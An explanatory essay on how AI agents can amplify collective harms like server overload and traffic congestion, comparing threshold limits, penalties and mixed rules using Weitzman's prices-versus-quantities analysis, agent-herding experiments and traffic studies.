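# Tipping points and damage curves in collective harms that AI agents could amplify

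## Damage curves, tipping points and what AI agents change

A collective harm is damage that many people or programs cause together, through acts that would each be nearly harmless alone. Rush-hour traffic is a familiar example. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer one. Many AI assistants, programs built on large language models that carry out tasks for a user, call the same online service, which can answer only a limited number of requests per minute. Each assistant works for a different user and cannot communicate with the others. An assistant that sends requests as fast as it can finishes its own user's job sooner. If too many do this, the service slows down for everyone, including users whose assistants held back.

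In a hypothetical example, ten assistants, each working for a different user, have a batch of requests to send. Each batch is worth 8 to the user who ordered it and causes 10 in damage through lost time, spread evenly across the ten users. Sending looks worthwhile because that user gains 8 and bears 1 of the damage, so all ten assistants send. Together, the users get 80 in benefits and suffer 100 in damage. If one assistant had held back, its user would have been worse off by 7 and the other nine better off by 9 in total.

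Such choices come too fast and too often for users to approve each one, but as Willis and colleagues point out, people can realistically control the general policy an assistant follows. In their simulations of larger groups, users who copied the assistants that earned more drifted toward selfish policies and low total welfare. A developer can build concern for other users into the policy in more than one way, and which is sensible depends on how the damage grows.

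### How damage grows with activity

The damage curve gives total harm to everyone as a function of total activity, such as the number of requests, car trips, fish caught or tickets bought. Its slope is the marginal damage, the extra total harm from one more unit. People tend to underestimate marginal damage because whoever adds the unit feels only part of it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, use a game in which a trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes on a road that carries *n* of the *N* drivers. If damage is measured in minutes of travel and 25 of 50 drivers are already on the road, a 26th driver has a trip of 61.6 minutes and adds 1.6 minutes to the trip of each of the other 25. The newcomer doesn't notice the 40 minutes this adds to the others' travel.

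Five shapes of damage curve cover most of the cases worth worrying about. The numbers in the table are made up, and each cell gives the total damage at a given level of activity.

| Shape of the damage curve | 2 units | 4 units | 6 units | 8 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Convex (steepening) | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Concave (flattening) | 36 | 64 | 84 | 96 | 100 |
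| Jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Jump with hysteresis, activity rising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Jump with hysteresis, activity falling | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the linear curve, every unit adds 10 to the harm, however many came before it. On the convex curve, the first two units add 4 and the last two add 36. Each road in the driving game has this shape, since total minutes rise with the square of the number of drivers. On the concave curve, early units do most of the harm and later ones add little because little is left to spoil. For example, the first radio at a quiet campsite ruins the quiet, so a tenth makes hardly any difference.

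A damage curve jumps when a system copes well up to a threshold and then fails. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a simple case in which each agent may request one unit of a resource with a fixed capacity (the most that a shared system can serve per unit of time). Requesting is the winning move only if total demand stays within that capacity. A game set up by Willis and colleagues shows how far the group's loss can exceed one player's saving. Each player can pay 1 toward preventing a disaster, and everybody receives 2 if at least half of them pay. With 256 players and exactly 128 paying, a payer who drops out saves 1, and the group loses 512.

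A tipping point is a level of activity, or of some remaining stock, beyond which damage jumps or the system moves to a worse state. In the table it lies between 6 and 8 units. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, describes tipping points as phase transitions. A small outside change, such as the arrival of some new agents, abruptly shifts the behaviour of the whole system. Mathematically, the change creates or destroys one of the states toward which the system settles.

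Sometimes two such states are possible at the same level of activity. The system can then show hysteresis, which means that it does not recover when activity returns to its earlier level, and activity has to fall much further. In the last two rows of the table, the system tips between 6 and 8 units as activity rises. Cutting activity back to 6 or even 4 units does not reduce the damage, which goes away only at 2. At 4 or 6 units the damage may be 0 or 100, and nobody can tell which from the current activity alone.

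History also matters for stock harms, which depend on what past activity has left. Flow harms depend only on current activity, like congestion that clears once the cars have gone home. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, give a small example of a stock harm. An organisation lets a team of agents draw on one pool of prepaid credits for an online service, and the pool refills once a day. No agent has a reason to save credits, so the pool runs out long before the refill and all the agents' tasks stall, including those of agents that used very little.

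That stock comes back each morning, but in a harvesting game from Willis and colleagues, the stock regrows only from what the players leave behind. Under their growth formula, a single round in which half the players harvest hard reduces a full stock to 62.5%. If everyone then shows restraint, the next round brings it back to only about 74%. If all the players harvest hard in the first round, the stock drops to zero and no later restraint can restore it, which is the extreme case of hysteresis.

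### Three rules an assistant could follow

An assistant's objective is the quantity it tries to maximize. Here, *b* is the benefit to its user, *x* is its own activity and *X* is everyone's combined activity.

Under a threshold rule, the assistant maximises *b* subject to *X* ≤ *L*, where *L* is a limit that somebody has chosen. The rule ignores harm below the limit and forbids activity above it (or penalises it so heavily that the effect is the same). Under a continuous penalty, the assistant maximises *b* − *px*, where *p* is the penalty per unit, applied from the first unit. The penalty per unit can be constant or rise with total activity. A mixed rule maximises *b* − *px* subject to *X* ≤ *L*. The limit may differ from the tipping point, which is a property of the road or the server. Whoever chooses the limit may set it well below the tipping point or, by misjudging where that point is,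 above it.

If each unit of activity in the table is worth 12 to the user who gets it, a threshold rule with a limit of 6 permits six units under every curve. The damage is then 60 on the linear curve, 36 on the convex one, 84 on the concave one and 0 on the two with a jump. If the system with hysteresis has already tipped, however, its damage stays at 100. Under a constant penalty of 10 per unit, all ten units go ahead because each is worth more than the penalty, and the damage is 100 in every row.

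If the value of a unit drops to 8, the constant penalty stops all activity, while the threshold rule still permits six units. A mixed rule with the same charge and limit permits six units when a unit is worth 12 and none when it is worth 8. A penalty can also follow the marginal damage. On the convex curve, the charge per unit would then be 2 for the first two units, 6 for the next two, and 10, 14 and 18 for the pairs after that. Assistants facing that schedule would stop at six units when a unit is worth 12 and at four when it is worth 8.

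All of this assumes that somebody knows the total. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, the agents learn at the start how many they are and what the capacity is. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies agents that know neither how many others there are nor that a capacity limit exists. Such an assistant cannot check whether *X* is below *L*. Its developer would have to give it a fixed share instead, say 0.6 units for each of ten assistants, and that share would be wrong as soon as an eleventh was added.

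### What changes when agents do the acting

All of these curves can arise without AI, as overfishing and traffic jams show. The case for expecting more trouble from AI agents rests on fairly ordinary properties of software that Hammond and colleagues describe: anyone can copy it cheaply, it acts quickly, and much of it may run on the same few models.

Because AI agents are easy to copy, each user can generate more activity. The survey's example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. A person with a telephone would give up after two or three calls. More activity per user moves everyone to the right along the damage curve, and the added damage depends on the curve's shape. If the same users go from 4 units to 8, the damage in the table doubles on the linear curve, quadruples on the convex one, rises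 by half on the concave one, and goes from 0 to 100 on the one with a jump.

Speed matters most near a tipping point because it leaves people less time to notice and intervene. The standard example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research cited by Hammond and colleagues found that high-frequency trading programs did not start the crash but contributed to it by exploiting brief imbalances in the market. Reid and colleagues think AI agents could cause similar feedback in ordinary commerce. They imagine shopping agents that all switch to a cheaper energy retailer, push up the new retailer's price, and then all leave again. This scenario is plausible, but nobody has documented a case. To limit the risk, they propose an enforced delay between an agent's decision and the transaction.

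The least obvious change is synchrony, where many agents act at the same moment or in the same way, so their demands add up instead of averaging out. Hammond and colleagues trace it to the cost of training. Few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so many seemingly separate agents may share one underlying model, along with its biases and mistakes, though they note that new developers had recently produced strong models for less money. Shared information also causes synchrony, since agents that read the same signal and reason alike will respond alike.

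Synchrony can increase damage even when average activity stays the same. Suppose activity swings between 4 and 8 units instead of holding steady at 6. On the linear curve, average damage is 60 either way. On the convex curve it rises from 36 to 40, and on the concave curve it falls from 84 to 80. On the curve with a jump, it rises from 0 to 50. With hysteresis, the first peak tips the system, activity of 4 units is not low enough to bring it back, and damage stays at 100.

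The driving game gives the clearest evidence that this happens with real models. Ezaki and colleagues had 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, choose between two identical roads. When a daily tip named the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes, close to the 60 minutes an even split would give. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch. About 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes even though the number of trips stayed the same. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but hardly any did, and the pattern was still there after 100 rounds.

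Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced, though the experiment was not designed to prove that. The agents showed almost no such variety.

It is less clear how far the result generalises. The warning also lengthened the average trip for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by about 3 and 5 minutes respectively. GPT-5.4 mini did better when the researchers let it reason before answering, with trips of 70 to 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna agents, at their default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road when given only the tip. The prompts also told every agent to consider how others might react, which probably encouraged this sort of second-guessing.

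Agents can also reduce a collective harm if something makes them spread out. In the driving game with 20 agents, trips were shortest on average when only five agents received the warning and the rest received plain travel times. Those trips averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no agents received the warning and 95 when all of them did.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and one last chance to submit it, either to a server that could take six jobs or to one that could take two. All nine saw the same correct record showing that the larger server was working again after a failure. With four of the five models tested, practically every agent chose the larger server, so at most six jobs went through while the smaller server stood idle.

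The researchers then showed each agent a different number without explaining its purpose. Completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.25 out of a possible eight with GPT-6.1 Sol, and from about 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine agents saw the same number, Gemini improved only to 5.5 jobs and Sol fell to 5.1, because whole groups reacted to the number in the same way. Sol's share of requests to the larger server was nearly the same in the two conditions (160 and 158 out of 216), so the gain came entirely from agents in the same group no longer behaving alike.

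The device does not work on every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 sent every request to the larger server regardless of the number it was shown, and GPT-6 Luna barely reacted to the number. In a separate test with only six jobs waiting, both models still crowded onto the larger server, but this caused no loss because the server had room for all six.

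## When a limit works better than a price

A developer who wants assistants to put less load on a shared server can cap their requests or charge them for each one. Economists have debated the same choice for fifty years, mostly for pollution, and they usually start from Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Weitzman compared a tax on emissions, which is a continuous penalty, with an emission standard, which is a threshold rule.

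With complete information, a limit and a price work equally well. Suppose the assistants sharing a server send *X* units of requests in total, and one more unit is worth 40 − 2*X* to the users. At 10 units, one more is worth 20. If one more unit also causes 20 in damage, 10 is the best total, and the developer can reach it with a limit of 10 units or a charge of 20 per unit.

### What the regulator does not know

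The choice between a limit and a charge starts to matter when the regulator is unsure how much users lose by holding back. A developer who writes one rule for all users is in this position, because the users know how badly they need a job done and the developer does not. Suppose every unit of activity turns out to be worth either 4 more or 4 less than the developer expected, with equal odds. Under the limit, the assistants stop at 10 in both cases. Under the charge, they stop at 12 in the first case and 8 in the second. The ideal is between 10 and 12 in the first case and between 8 and 10 in the second, because activity should rise when it is worth more, but each extra unit does more damage than the one before.

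Weitzman worked out which rule comes closer. With the symbols adapted to harmful activity, his formula is

Δ = *σ*²(*c* − *d*) / (2*c*²)

Δ is the expected net benefit under the best price minus that under the best limit, so the price is better when Δ is positive. *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of giving up one more unit, here 4² = 16. *c* is the rate at which that cost rises as users give up more units, here 2. *d* is the slope of marginal damage, which is how much more harm each unit does than the previous one. The price is better when *c* is larger than *d*, and the limit is better when *d* is larger.

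The table works this out for three values of *d*. Losses are measured against a regulator who knew everything.

| Slope of marginal damage (*d*) | Ideal activity if units are worth more / less | Average loss under a charge of 20 | Average loss under a limit of 10 | Advantage of the price (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.6 / 8.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | +3 |
| 2 | 11 / 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 10.5 / 9.5 | 9 | 1 | −8 |

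The formula is exact if marginal damage and marginal cost are straight lines. Otherwise, it is an approximation that holds near the target. Uncertainty about the damage doesn't affect the choice between a limit and a price, because it causes the same expected loss under both, unless damage and the cost of restraint tend to rise and fall together, which favours the limit.

Some of Weitzman's examples of very steep marginal damage are close to tipping points. One is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Another is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. A government that offered airlines a price per flight would get flights from whoever could supply them most cheaply, but it might not get enough.

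A low value of *c* is just as bad for a price. If every unit is worth about the same, a small error in the charge produces far too much activity or none at all. That is why the constant penalty in the earlier example allowed either all ten units or none. Assistants that do near-identical jobs for similar users come close to this case. Weitzman also noticed that a price can do disastrously worse than a limit if *d* is very large or *c* is very small, but can do enormously better only in a narrow set of circumstances. A planner who is unsure of both slopes therefore has some reason to prefer the limit.

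So far we have treated the group as a single agent. Suppose instead that ten assistants share the activity in the last row of the table, and the limit gives each a fixed share of 1 unit. If their users' needs always rise and fall together, Δ stays at −8. If the needs are independent, unexpected changes in them largely cancel out in the total, while a price still lets the assistants with the most valuable jobs do more. Weitzman's formula for many producers then gives Δ = +2.8, so the price works better. The limit works better again once the correlation between the users' needs exceeds about 0.26.

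The case for a limit is therefore stronger when agents act in sync. It is stronger still when they do so only because they reason alike, as in the driving game, since the resulting swings in total activity don't benefit the agents' users.

### A test with catastrophic damage

A tipping point seems to call for a limit because it looks like the extreme case of steeply rising marginal damage. Pizer (2003) tested that view in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, using a model of the world economy and climate adapted from one by the economist William Nordhaus. He ran it through more than a thousand possible futures that differed in factors such as economic growth, the cost of cutting emissions and the sensitivity of the climate.

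In the model, warming of *T* degrees destroys a share *z*/(1 + *z*) of the world's output, where *z* = 0.013(*T*/3)^*k*. The exponent *k* sets how steeply losses rise with warming. With *k* = 2, the loss is 1.3% at three degrees and 4.9% at six. With *k* = 12, the loss is still 1.3% at three degrees, but it reaches 29% at four and 86% at five. Pizer varied *k* from 2 to 12. For each value, he searched for the carbon tax and the emission limit (with tradable permits) that did the most good on average, each fixed in advance for 2010 to 2060.

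With *k* = 2, the best tax gained $138 billion over doing nothing, and the best limit gained only $20 billion. With *k* = 12, each gained more than $34 trillion, and the limit led by just over $600 billion. Pizer calls this lead barely 1% of the gain, though it is closer to 2% by his own figures. The two policies gained about the same amount near *k* = 6, where six degrees of warming would already destroy almost half of the world's output. The limit never beat the tax by more than 10% in any of his runs.

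He gives two reasons. The first is that preventing a catastrophe is worth so much that any policy strict enough to do it captures nearly all of the gain. The second is that governments can limit emissions but not temperature. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a ton of carbon causes, so a limit or tax that is safe in the worst case has to be stricter than necessary in most other cases.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because it compares both policies with doing nothing. A government that has already decided to act would still lose $600 billion by choosing the wrong one. Pizer replies that differences in enforcement or in the use of tax revenue could easily matter as much. He also admits that a tax might not guarantee safety. A tax could do so in his simulations because they contain a finite number of futures, but it had to rise from $35 per ton of carbon in 2010 to over $500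 in 2060.

The second reason also applies well to software. A developer can count an assistant's requests, but one request may require far more work from the server than another. A limit on requests therefore leaves the load uncertain, so the limit has to be well below the point where the server fails.

### When nobody knows where the tipping point is

Pizer assumed the regulator knows that damage starts to rise steeply at three degrees. Without that assumption, much of the case for a limit disappears. In a side calculation, he set *k* = 6 and moved the steep part of the curve up or down by a random amount, so that it was 95% likely to lie between −3 and 9 degrees. The damage was still severe, but the uncertainty about where it would start made the average loss rise about as gradually as a quadratic curve.

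The same thing happens with a server. Suppose a crash costs its users 1,000,000, and the tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40,000 and 60,000 requests an hour. Each further request in that range has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing the crash, so its expected cost is 50. Expected damage is zero up to 40,000 requests, then rises at a constant rate to 500,000 at 50,000 requests and 1,000,000 at 60,000. A price works best when damage rises at a constant rate. A limit of 40,000 would be safe, but it would also block a further request worth 200 to its user. A charge of 50 on each request beyond 40,000 would allow that request and stop those worth less than 50.

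A charge of 50 is right for someone who fixes the rule beforehand. An observer who sees the server still running at 50,000 requests knows that the tipping point is higher, so the next request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the crash, and its expected damage is 100. At 59,000 requests, the expected damage of the next request is 1,000. A charge updated as requests accumulate would therefore rise steeply and, near the top of the range, work much like a limit.

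A limit also becomes a good choice again when the developer has a better idea of where the tipping point is. If the developer knows that it lies between 49,500 and 50,500, each request in that band adds 1,000 in expected harm, and requests below the band add none. For most purposes, a limit of 49,500 is then as good as any price and much simpler.

The calculation above treats a sure loss of 50 and a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 as equally bad. That is reasonable for an outage that ends within the hour, but harder to defend for a collapse with hysteresis, where the 1,000,000 would have to include everything lost until activity falls far enough for the system to recover. The calculation also does not cover how groups of people behave when the tipping point is uncertain, which experimenters have studied separately.

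### When one more request almost certainly does nothing

Philosophers use the same kind of calculation for voting and shopping. One purchase rarely changes how much a farm or factory produces, but it has a small chance of triggering a large change. Multiplying that chance by the size of the change can give about the average harm per purchase. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2018), Budolfson argues against this reasoning as Shelly Kagan, Peter Singer and others have used it. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), his point is that supply chains contain buffers. Someone who knows about them can be much more confident than the average suggests that the total is far from any point where one purchase would matter.

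The objection is arithmetically sound. Suppose the server fails at exactly 50,000 requests an hour, and demand follows a bell curve around 30,000 with a standard deviation of 4,000. Dividing the loss of 1,000,000 by 50,000 gives 20 per request, but one more request adds only about 0.0004 in expected damage. On an evening when demand averages 48,000, one more request adds about 88. A constant charge of 20 is far too high in the first case and much too low in the second.

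*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, contains a good reply. If the total is so far from the tipping point that one person's restraint is pointless, restraint by the whole group is usually pointless too. When both are pointless, what each person should do doesn't conflict with what the group should do. At 30,000 requests an hour, the server would run no better if a thousand users held back.

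AI agents can cause harm together when each one relies on past traffic to judge that the total is low. Suppose a developer gives 20,000 assistants a new habit that adds one request an hour each. Each assistant sees that last week's traffic averaged 30,000 and correctly concludes that one extra request would be harmless. Together they raise the average to 50,000, where the server has an even chance of failing. If demand had been exactly 30,000, their requests would have been certain to crash it, causing damage of 50 per added request. Because the developer chooses for all the copies at once, the developer needs to calculate the expected damage from all their requests together.

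### Severe uncertainty and stock harm

Smearing requires a probability for every possible location of the tipping point, and Weitzman's formula requires one for every possible cost. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, compares limits and prices when the evidence does not supply such probabilities for the cost of restraint. He judges each policy by its worst expected result among all the probability distributions that the evidence allows. If the evidence gives only upper and lower bounds, the best limit is never worse than the best price. The limit is strictly better if people know only that restraint gets more expensive as they do more of it, not how fast.

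If the cost of restraint levels off just below the price, a price can also make people cut back much further than the regulator intended. They then give up activity worth almost the full price to prevent much smaller damage. A limit prevents this excessive cutback. When the evidence supports some probabilities but not others, whether a limit works better than a price depends on how much of the uncertainty those probabilities cover.

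How much weight this deserves depends on whether the worst case is the right standard. A developer with records of a million similar jobs can estimate the probabilities fairly well and use Weitzman's formula. For a new kind of agent on an unfamiliar service, Hill's approach seems more suitable.

Weitzman's formula also assumes a flow harm. Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, studied a stock harm, using numbers chosen to fit greenhouse gases. Taxes did better than quotas across the published range of damage estimates. But the case for quotas strengthened as the existing stock of pollution grew, because only a quota lets the regulator know next year's stock for certain. There are exceptions, such as Jensen and Vestergaard's (2003) fishery model, in which uncertainty about the fish themselves favours a tax.

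Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, found a further reason to doubt the preference for taxes. A new technology that makes it cheaper to cut emissions this year will usually do so in later years too. People will then pollute less in future, so the stock of pollution will stay lower and a unit emitted today will do less harm. Because the marginal damage falls along with the cost of cutting emissions, a tax makes people cut back more than they should.

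This can reverse the result in the first row of the earlier table, where marginal damage rises only a quarter as fast as the cost of restraint and the average loss is 3 lower under the price than under the limit. Suppose that whenever a unit is worth 4 more or less than expected, its marginal damage also shifts by 2 in the same direction. The ideal change in activity then shrinks from 1.6 units to 0.8, but the assistants still respond to the charge by changing their activity by 2. The average loss becomes 1.8 under the price and 0.8 under the limit, so the limit does better even though neither slope has changed.

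Limits on stock harms can also be more flexible about timing. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* concludes that regulators should let holders of stock-pollutant permits save them for later. An assistant that draws on a slowly refilling pool could likewise carry unused allowance over to the next day. Carrying allowance over would be risky for a flow harm such as server load, because many assistants might use their saved allowance in the same hour.

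### Combining a limit with a price

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed using a limit and a price together. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) explains that under this scheme the regulator hands out tradable permits up to a chosen total and sells extra ones at a fixed trigger price. The scheme acts as a limit if the trigger price is so high that nobody buys extras, and as a tax if the regulator hands out so few permits that everyone has to buy them.

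In the example with *d* = 6, the developer could hand out permits for 9.5 units and sell more at 23 each. When units are worth less than expected, the assistants use their permits and stop at 9.5. When units are worth more, the assistants buy extra permits until the next unit is worth only 23, which happens at 10.5. Both totals are ideal, whereas the price alone lost 9 on average and the limit alone lost 1. The combination matches the ideal exactly only because the example has two possible outcomes.

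In Pizer's 1997 climate simulations, which did not include a catastrophe, the best tax gained $337 billion, the best permit system gained $69 billion, and the best combination of the two gained only slightly more than the tax. The combination was more useful for limiting the cost of a badly chosen target. Holding emissions to their 1990 level had much better results when polluters could buy extra permits at $100 per ton of carbon than when they could not.

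Strong demand can push use past such a limit, which is dangerous if a tipping point lies just beyond it. A mixed rule avoids this because nobody can exceed its hard limit by paying more. The price handles ordinary variation in the value of requests, and the hard limit only has to prevent the collapse.

When an assistant can see only its own activity, neither the price nor the limit can depend on the total. *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (Weitzman, 1978) derives the best rule for this case, assuming that marginal costs and marginal damage are linear. The rule is a price plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target, so the charge for one more unit rises steadily with the assistant's own use. The less independent the users' needs are, the faster the charge should rise. For the ten assistants with *d* = 6, each aiming at 1 unit, it should rise by 6 per unit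 of an assistant's own activity if the needs are independent. If the needs always coincide, it should rise by 60 per unit, and the rule is then close to a fixed quota.

A charge that rises in steps is easier to administer. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, worked out the best schedule for any number of steps and found conditions under which more steps are always better. But under their schemes, heavy users pay more for their last unit than light users do, so some of the restraint comes from people who find it harder to cut back.

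### Finding the price that enforces a limit

A developer may know the limit but not the price that would hold activity to it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, has a standard way of finding that price during training. The program maximises *b* − *λ*(*X* − *L*), where *b* is the benefit to users, *X* is the total activity, *L* is the limit, and *λ*, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price per unit of activity. After each round, training adds *s*(*X* − *L*) to *λ*, where *s* is a chosen step size, so the price rises while activity is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while activity is under it.

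With units worth 40 − 2*X*, a limit of 10 and a step size of 1, the price starts at 0 and activity at 20. The price then rises to 10, 15 and 17.5, and activity falls to 15, 12.5 and 11.25. The price settles at 20 and activity at 10, the same price and limit that a fully informed regulator would have chosen. With a step size of 0.1, activity is still about 16 after ten rounds. With a step size of 4, the price alternates forever between 0 and 40, and activity between 20 and 0. Weitzman pointed to this problem in 1974, arguing that searching for the right price by small adjustments is no easier than searching for the right quantity.

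The method does not enforce the limit while it is still searching. In the example, activity starts at twice the limit and stays above it in every round shown. That does no harm in a simulator, but the first round would crash a live server with a tipping point at 12 units. The constraint also usually applies to an average over many runs, so activity that swings above and below the limit can satisfy it and still trigger a collapse. Anyone using the method near a tipping point also needs a hard cut-off.

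### What each rule requires an agent to know

A regulator needs the same knowledge of costs and damage to pick the right price as to pick the right limit. Weitzman made this point to reject the argument, sometimes made by economists, that prices require less information. Prices and limits differ in what the agent has to know when it acts.

| Rule | What its author must know | What the agent must know |
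|---|---|---|
| Limit on the total | Where damage jumps or steepens | Everyone's combined activity right now |
| Fixed share of the total | The same, plus the number of agents | Its own share and its own activity |
| Constant penalty | Marginal damage near the expected total | Its own activity and what a unit is worth |
| Penalty that rises with the total | The whole damage curve | The combined activity, or a posted price |
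| Penalty that rises with the agent's own activity | The slope of marginal damage, the number of agents and how closely their needs move together | Its own activity and what a unit is worth |
| Price adjusted to hold a limit | The limit, plus regular measurements of the total | The current price and what a unit is worth |
| Mixed rule | What both of its parts require | What both of its parts require |

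Only whoever writes the rule needs to know where the tipping point is. Agents that cannot see the total can be given a posted price instead of a fixed share, but only if somebody measures the total and updates the price before the agents' behaviour changes again.

The table also assumes that a single party writes the rule and cares about all of the damage. But several developers may each write the rule for their own assistants. Weitzman (2019) studied regulators in that position in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*. He found that when their uncertainties are independent, each does best by applying the original formula to its own costs and benefits. A developer whose users suffer a tenth of the damage would then use a slope of 0.6 instead of the true slope of 6, and might choose a price for a harm that calls for a limit.

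## Road traffic from rising delay to gridlock

A road can carry only a limited number of cars an hour, and when too many drivers use it at once, it may carry fewer than that. Traffic engineers describe this using density (the number of cars per kilometre of road), flow (the number of cars passing a point each hour) and speed. Flow equals density times speed.

If speed in a lane falls evenly from 80 km/h when the lane is empty to zero at 100 cars per kilometre, then at 25 cars per kilometre traffic moves at 60 km/h and 1,500 cars pass each hour. At 50 cars per kilometre, speed drops to 40 km/h but flow rises to 2,000 cars per hour, the most this lane can carry. At 75, speed drops to 20 km/h and flow falls back to 1,500. The lane therefore carries 1,500 cars per hour both when a kilometre takes one minute to drive and when it takes three.

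Real highways show the same pattern. Access Magazine printed traffic counts from Interstate 10 in California. At 5 pm, 530 vehicles passed in five minutes, traveling at 65 miles per hour. At 9 am, 493 passed in the same length of time, at 35 miles per hour. Dividing flow by speed gives about 98 vehicles per mile in the afternoon and 168 in the morning. There were 72% more vehicles on each mile of road in the morning, but 7% fewer got through.

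These counts don't prove that the crowding reduced the road's capacity. A detector in the middle of a queue measures the flow that the bottleneck ahead lets through, which may be no lower than before. So Small and Chu, in *Hypercongestion*, warn economists against using the speed-flow curve to calculate the cost of extra traffic.

### What one more car costs the others

Planners often estimate delay with a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964:

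time = free-flow time × (1 + 0.15 × (volume/capacity)^4)

The delay is about 1% when volume is half of capacity, 15% when it equals capacity, and 76% when it is 1.5 times capacity.

The cost to other drivers follows from the slope of total travel time. Let *T* be the free-flow time, *V* the volume, *C* the capacity and *r* = *V*/*C*. All the drivers together spend *T*(*V* + 0.15*V*^5/*C*^4), and one more car raises this by *T*(1 + 0.75*r*^4). The new driver's own trip accounts for *T*(1 + 0.15*r*^4). The others bear the remaining 0.6*Tr*^4, which is four times the delay that the new driver suffers. For a trip with a free-flow time of 20 minutes, the figures are:

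| Volume/capacity | Trip time (minutes) | Delay to the new driver (minutes) | Delay added for all other drivers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.5 | 35.2 | 15.2 | 60.8 |

The factor of four comes from the exponent. If delay rose in proportion to volume, each driver would impose as much delay as they suffered. A toll based on the wrong exponent would therefore be far too high or too low.

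The last row needs some caution, because no road can pass 50% more cars than its capacity. The extra cars queue, and their wait depends on how long demand has exceeded capacity, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a bottleneck can pass 6,000 cars an hour, and 6,600 arrive in the first hour and 5,700 in each hour after that. The queue grows to 600 cars, with a wait of six minutes, then shrinks by 300 cars an hour and disappears two hours later.

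One extra car that arrives just as the queue starts takes up 0.6 seconds of the bottleneck's capacity, delaying every car behind it by 0.6 seconds until the queue clears. Across 18,000 cars, that adds up to three hours of delay, although the driver of the extra car hardly waits. A driver who arrives shortly before the queue clears waits about as briefly but delays almost nobody. The same arithmetic applies to requests queueing at an overloaded server.

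### Four measurements of the curve

Researchers who measured real traffic got rather different shapes. *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing* (Kreindler, 2024) covers all of Bangalore, and *Existence of urban-scale macroscopic fundamental diagrams* (Geroliminis and Daganzo, 2008) covers the centre of Yokohama. *An empirical test of hypercongestion in highway bottlenecks* (Anderson and Davis, 2020) tests for a loss of capacity at single bottlenecks in California, as Cassidy and Bertini (1999) had done around Toronto.

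| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kreindler | About 140,000 GPS trips in Bangalore, set against Google Maps travel times on 30 routes | Minutes per kilometre rise in a straight line with the number of vehicles on the road |
| Anderson and Davis | Flow before and after a queue forms at three bottlenecks | No loss of capacity |
| Cassidy and Bertini | Flow before and after a queue forms at bottlenecks around Toronto | Flow up to about 10% lower once cars queue |
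| Geroliminis and Daganzo | 500 road detectors and 140 taxis in 10 square kilometres of Yokohama | Flow peaks at a speed of about 13 km/h and falls as more cars crowd in |

Bangalore is one of the most congested cities in India, yet its delays rise surprisingly steadily as traffic density increases. Kreindler used the predictable rise and fall of traffic over the day to estimate how much each increase slows everyone down. Each increase in density equal to 10% of the average added about 0.1 minutes per kilometre, at both dawn and rush hour. If delay is modelled as a power of density, an exponent of 1.06 or higher does not fit the data.

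Total damage is still convex, as in Ezaki and colleagues' driving game. A seven-kilometre trip adds a total of 1.3 minutes to other people's driving if it starts at 7 am, and 14.6 minutes if it starts at 9 am. But the 9 am trip takes 26 minutes, so the driver bears well over half of the combined time. At a highway bottleneck, the driver's share can be close to zero.

A straight line also implies that Bangalore's traffic had not reached a tipping point. If each added car raises the time per kilometre by the same amount, flow approaches a ceiling but never falls. Kreindler expects travel time to rise more steeply at some higher level of traffic, when streets overflow and vehicles block intersections, but the city did not seem to reach that level even at rush hour.

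The disagreement about bottlenecks is harder to settle. Traffic fluctuates from minute to minute, and a queue is most likely to start just after an unusually large bunch of cars arrives. Comparing that burst with the average flow afterwards will show a drop even if capacity hasn't changed. Because this makes a drop easy to find, Anderson and Davis's failure to find one is some evidence that capacity doesn't fall when a queue forms. But they studied only three sites, and a merge where drivers force their way in may behave differently from a tunnel.

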